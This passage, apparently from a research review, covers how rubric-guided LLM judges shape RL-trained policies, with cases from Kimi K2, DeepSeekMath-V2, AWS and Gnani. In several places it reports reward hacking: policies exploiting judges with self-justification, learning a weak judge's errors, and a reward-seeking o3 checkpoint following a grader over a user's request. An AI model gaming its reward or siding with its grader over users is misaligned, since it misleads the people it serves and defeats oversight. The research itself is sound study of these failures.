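ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each dimension, such as a rule that the dimension doesn't count if the answer delays urgent care. The text the judge reads includes both the grouping and the clauses. The table shows the results when DeepSeek-V4-Pro applies the criteria.

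| How the judge scored answers in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate criteria, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| The same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

These results are good evidence that a judge's prompt can redirect training, because different instructions produced measurably different policies while the judge's weights stayed the same. RewardAnything's case study, by comparison, trained only one policy with that judge. But every trained policy in the table was much less appropriate than the original model, and ProRubric did no better than asking for one overall score. ProRubric still adds up points across dimensions, so extra material can still raise the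 score.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of the rubric at each training step. This makes it harder for the policy to earn high scores with a fixed template.

### Accurate judges and useful judges

A more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), prompted judges assessed each criterion with either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Policies trained on ratings scored higher than those trained on verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings tested.

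Tied scores help explain this result. GRPO learns from score differences within a group of answers, and ratings produced fewer ties, so a somewhat less accurate judge can provide more signal. Many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on accuracy alone than for always using ratings.

Zhang and colleagues also used judges to choose among answers from policies with fixed weights. The chosen answer scored 7.8 points higher on average than a single answer when the judge picked from 4, and 17.2 points higher when it picked from 40. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, assigned these scores. If it used the same kind of rubric as the judges, the gains could hide the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

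Beam search, a form of tree search, had mixed results. With the largest search, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on medical questions rose from 26.4 to 52.3 under the better of two judges. But Llama-3.1-8B scored lower on science questions with search (40.5 to 54.8) than without it (55.1). The judge had to predict how good an unfinished answer would become, which is harder than checking a complete answer against a rubric.

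Rare flaws also affect selection less than they do training. At the natural rate Lyu and colleagues measured, a batch of 40 answers would contain one of their worthless patterns only about 0.4% of the time, but training can make that pattern the policy's usual answer.

### How the objective moves into the policy

An edit to the judge's prompt takes effect at different times in selection and in training. In best-of-N and beam search, the judge computes r(x, y; c, θ) afresh for each question, so new criteria c apply to the next one. A trained policy has its own weights, φ, which depend on the criteria in use during training:

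φ = result of training on r(x, y; c_old, θ)

The policy then answers x using φ, without consulting the judge. Replacing c_old changes the scores its answers would get, but changing the answers requires retraining the policy. In the medical experiment, for example, giving the judge the ProRubric text after training would not have shortened the answers of the policy trained on separate criteria, so each version of the rubric needed its own training run.

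Mahmoud and colleagues devised a way to measure how much of a rubric has moved into a policy's weights. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and compute how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative. For example, if the two averages are −0.9 and −0.7, the gap is −0.2. A gap close to zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it could read the rubric.

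With the stronger judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking or grew again partway through, although the judge's scores were still rising. The gap also closely tracked the panel's scores. This suggests that the policy had begun to learn the weaker judge's errors instead of the rubric. Training passes on the standard the judge applies, including its learned default. If a model's revisions have made the rubric drift, the policy will learn that drift too.

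Training a policy further with a new rubric may not fully redirect it, because training can reinforce only the kinds of answers the policy still produces. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judge accepted a second pattern more readily than the one the policy had learned to exploit, but the second pattern never took over because it had disappeared from the policy's answers. Similarly, a policy that has learned to write only long answers might rarely produce the short ones a new rubric would reward. Starting again from the original model could work better.

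Researchers can also use a judge's feedback to revise an agent's written instructions instead of its weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) does this with scores and explanations for each criterion. A person can then read and edit the revised instructions directly, without retraining the agent.

Some policies may also respond to a new standard without further training on the judge's scores, because they have learned to aim for whatever they think their grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. In their promise-keeping test, a late checkpoint of o3 behaved very differently depending on its beliefs about the grader. o3's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also grew during training, on average across 14 coding tests. In gpt-oss-120b, reversing the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences changed its behavior by 33 percentage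 points on average, compared with 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

Højmark and colleagues changed these beliefs by fine-tuning on invented documents, so their main experiments don't show that a prompt would have the same effect. They also describe a case where a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, while other text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model decided to follow the grader. The example was hand-picked, but it shows that information about a grader can change a model's behavior without changing its weights.

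For a policy like this, part of the objective lies in its beliefs about the judge. Editing the judge's prompt would affect the policy only if it learned of the change, and false information about the judge could redirect it just as well. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against bad behavior may only teach such a policy what earns reward in that setting, without changing its tendency to seek reward.

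## How developers change the standard in systems they have built

Developers can change the standard in a working system by editing a judge's rubric, retraining the judge or changing the code that turns verdicts into rewards. They then have to retrain the policy to change its answers. Their technical reports describe examples of each kind of change but rarely measure the effect of a new rubric on its own.

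According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), developers increasingly use rubric-like criteria to train major models, including DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. For example, GLM-5's developers defined criteria such as expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues for chat and role-playing. The survey notes that reports often document these practices only in part. Companies also choose what to publish, so they may leave out changes that failed or tests they ran.

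### A critic whose weights keep changing

Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, judged its own answers on tasks that a program could not check, such as creative writing. It compared pairs of its responses using written rubrics and ranked them, and the rankings provided the training reward.

The core rubrics covered clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Moonshot added stricter rules against tricks for earning high scores, so a response could not open with praise for the user or explain why it was good. Policies in other experiments fooled their judges with the kind of self-justification that the second rule bans. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request.

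The critic first learned to judge from preference data during supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, K2 also attempted tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems, and the developers used the results to keep updating the critic. The updated critic then ranked the next batch of open-ended responses under the rubrics. At training step t, its ranking depends on

r(x, y; c, θ_t),

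where the rubrics c can stay the same while the weights θ_t change. The rubrics name the qualities to compare, and the updates are meant to improve the critic's judgment as the policy improves. But results from math problems contain no direct information about tone or flattery, so their effect on these criteria is hard to predict. The critic could rank the same two responses differently at two points in training, even under identical rubrics.

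Moonshot made some rubrics mandatory and let the critic weigh the others against the preferences it had already learned, so those preferences were a deliberate part of the standard.

The developers acknowledged that their rubrics might encourage overconfidence by rewarding clear, single answers and penalizing disclaimers. This problem is in the rubrics' text, so the natural remedy is to write better rubrics.

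*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a wider use of judges that write their assessments, covering coding and search agents as well as chat. Programs check what they can, and the judges assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different tasks, partly to make it harder for a policy to exploit any one of them. If the judges' rankings follow each rubric, Moonshot is routinely changing their standard through the prompt, but the report gives no figures for how much the rankings change. It describes the judges as aligned with Kimi's values but doesn't separate the influence of the rubrics from that of the weights.

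### One scoring guide for every proof

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs under a written guide:

| Score | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The proof is complete, and every step is clearly justified |
| 0.5 | The proof is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details |
| 0 | The proof has a fatal error or a severe gap |

The guide adds that a proof may rely on a published result only if it also proves that result. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs by these rules, and the verifier trained with GRPO on this reward:

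reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

The format term is 1 if the output contains the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. For a fatally flawed proof, a predicted score of 0 earns the full reward, 0.5 earns half and 1 earns nothing.

This reward ignores the verifier's reasons, so the verifier could invent a fault and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the critiques, and used the grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is then multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. The average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. However, the meta-verifier provided these grades as well as the training signal, so the verifier may partly have learned to get higher grades without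 writing better critiques.

The verifier reads a rubric for grading proofs, but the rubric was the same in every training example. As with GenRM's fixed question, the labels determined what training rewarded. If DeepSeek wanted to let proofs cite published theorems without proving them, it could edit the relevant line of the rubric in seconds. But the training labels followed the old rule, and Shao and colleagues did not test whether the verifier would follow a new one. DeepSeek would also have to edit the prompts of the meta-verifier and the generator, the policy that writes the proofs, because both contain the rubric.

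The finished verifier can grade either a proof or a critique, depending on the prompt. Training covered both tasks, so this is weak evidence that a prompt could introduce a standard the verifier had never learned.

Retraining for a new standard might also require new expert labels. In the last two rounds of training, an automated process replaced human graders. The verifier assessed each proof several times, and repeated meta-verification removed critiques whose reported faults it did not confirm. If enough of the remaining critiques gave the lowest score, the proof was labeled with that score. A proof with no confirmed faults was labeled 1. The developers discarded unclear cases or could send them to experts.

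Repeated checks help find subtle errors. If one check finds a certain flaw 20% of the time, at least one of eight independent checks finds it 83% of the time. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment. But the verifier produced those labels using its existing standard, so the same process could carry an old rule into the next version even after DeepSeek had edited the guide.

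A developer can also make acceptance stricter through code alone, by requiring a proof to pass more checks. In its most intensive searches, the system refined its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. A correct proof with a 99% chance of passing each independent check would pass all 64 only about 53% of the time. Experts who read the highest-scoring proofs found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

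### Who gets to read the rules

DeepSeek's generator is given the scoring guide in its prompt and grades its own proof. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the proof is fatally flawed, an accurate and well-reasoned self-assessment earns 0.24, while one that calls the proof perfect earns nothing.

During reinforcement learning in deliberative alignment, OpenAI's safety training method from 2024, the judge was given OpenAI's written safety rules, but the model being trained did not have them in its prompt. If OpenAI edited those rules, only the judge would receive the new version. DeepSeek's generator, by contrast, would receive an edited guide immediately, although its weights might still reflect the old one.

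### Judges without an editable rubric

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a judge, built on Nova 2.0 Lite, that writes a new rubric for every case. AWS describes it in *Rubric Based Judge*. Given a prompt and two responses, the judge writes weighted criteria for that prompt and scores both responses on each one. In AWS's example, one criterion is that the code accepts only positive prices, and its weight is 0.3. A score of 4 out of 5 on this criterion becomes (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, which adds 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 to the response's total.

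The judge also gives an explicit preference, which AWS uses as the verdict. The totals only help users understand the comparison. The verdict could be A even if response A had a total of 0.65 and response B had 0.78. Recalculating the totals with different weights would therefore not change the official verdict.

Users can change settings such as the temperature and the maximum output length, but the model is fixed and the input has no separate field for criteria. They could add criteria to the prompt that the two responses answered, but this would also change the task the responses appear to answer. As in DeepSeek-GRM, the criteria come from the judge's weights. AWS does not describe how it trained the judge or report any test of steering it.

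In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) at Gnani.AI trained a judge whose standard came from preference labels. The company develops models for English and eight Indian languages. The judge, based on the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, reasons about two responses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. Most of its training examples came from pairs in Indian languages, which Gemini Flash had labeled on a seven-point scale.

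The judge earned 4 points for a correct ranking. It lost points when its scores differed from the labels or contradicted its ranking, and it lost 8 points when a program could not read its verdict. On RM-Bench, the finished judge scored 90.8, while a judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3. On JudgeBench, its score fell from 88.3 to 83.7 when it was limited to 4,096 tokens, because some evaluations ended before the verdict. Raj and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with human preferences in the Indian languages.

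They then trained a policy on the judge's rankings. The policy's score rose by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But it lost between 24 and 38 F1 points on tasks that require a short answer copied from a passage. The right words still appeared about as often, but the policy now put them in a full sentence. If a 12-word sentence contains the correct two-word answer, recall is perfect but precision is only one sixth, so F1 is 0.29 instead of 1.

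Translation suffered more. When the target language was English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often copied the original text instead of translating it.

Raj and colleagues repaired the policy, not the judge. They had the policy write answers and trained it to match the next-token probabilities of its earlier version, from before training with the judge. This recovered 81% of the losses on six benchmarks. The policy kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and math, but its score on Indic grade-school math fell by 4.8 points. The 29,988 prompts used for the repair contained no translation or short-answer extraction, so the restored behavior came from the earlier version's probabilities. Because the judge's standard had not changed, further training with it could produce the same losses again.

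### The changes that developers tested

The tests in these reports mostly concern rewards outside the judge's prompt. Gnani's judge, for example, was not given the policy's reasoning, so the researchers controlled the reasoning's length with a separate reward. Rewarding the shortest reasoning cut its average length from 6,020 characters to zero, while the scores the judge gave improved. A target that discouraged both short and long reasoning still cut the length by 60% and lowered the policy's score on AIME, a math competition, by more than 25 points. The final version penalized reasoning only when it exceeded a generous limit.

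Moonshot used code to make its models more concise. During alternating phases of training, an answer over a length budget lost its reward, but only on problems the model already solved often enough. The budget did not apply in the other phases, so the model could still learn to use long reasoning on hard problems. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* found that this reduced Kimi K2 Thinking's output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance.

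A change to the reward can also differ from what the developer specified. In another run, Raj and colleagues took 70% of the prompts from tasks scored by the judge and 30% from math and multiple-choice questions scored by a program. The policy answered each prompt 16 times. If its chance of solving a problem is p, all 16 answers get the same score with probability

p^16 + (1 − p)^16.

This is 44% when p is 0.95. Such a group provides no training signal, so the system discarded it. This removed 35% to 49% of the program-scored groups but none of the judge-ranked groups, because the judge's forced rankings always produced differences. The actual mixture was therefore closer to 80:20, and the researchers stopped the run.

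The researchers' most direct test of a changed objective involved the language of the answers. They had trained the released Gnani model with rewards that did not require an answer in the requested language. During that training, the share of English answers to extraction questions in Indian languages rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The researchers trained a second version from the same earlier model, using rewards that covered Indian languages. It scored 33 F1 points higher than the released model on one extraction test. Other training settings also differed, so the language reward may not explain the whole gain.

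The second version also usually made one tool call at a time, even when a task required several at once, and its score on a test of parallel calls fell from 69.5 to 0.5. In 95 of 96 cases examined, it made the missing call on the next turn. It had learned to wait because the training environment always returned a result after each call.

Developers ran these tests during development, and none of the reports describes how a judge behaved when its standard was changed after release. Comparing Kimi K2 with K2.5 would not isolate the effect of such a change, because Moonshot changed the model and much of its training along with the rubrics.

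| System | Source of the criteria | What the developer trained | How to change the standard | Reported test of a changed judging standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2's critic | Rubrics by Moonshot's staff | The critic and the policy | Edit the rubrics or change the critic's training, then train the policy further | None |
| Kimi K2.5's judges | Several rubrics for different tasks | The policy; the report gives few details about the judges' training | Edit or replace the rubrics, then train the policy further | None |
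| DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier | A scoring guide by DeepSeek's researchers | The verifier, the meta-verifier and the generator | Edit the guide in all three prompts, and probably collect new labels and retrain | None |
| Deliberative alignment's judge | OpenAI's written safety rules | The policy, using the judge's scores | Edit the rules and retrain the policy | None |
| Amazon's rubric judge | The judge, separately for each prompt | Not described | No direct control for users; Amazon could change the judge's instructions or weights | None |
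| Gnani's judge | Preference labels from Gemini Flash | The judge and the policy | Relabel the pairs, retrain the judge, then retrain the policy | None for the judge; several for other parts of the reward |
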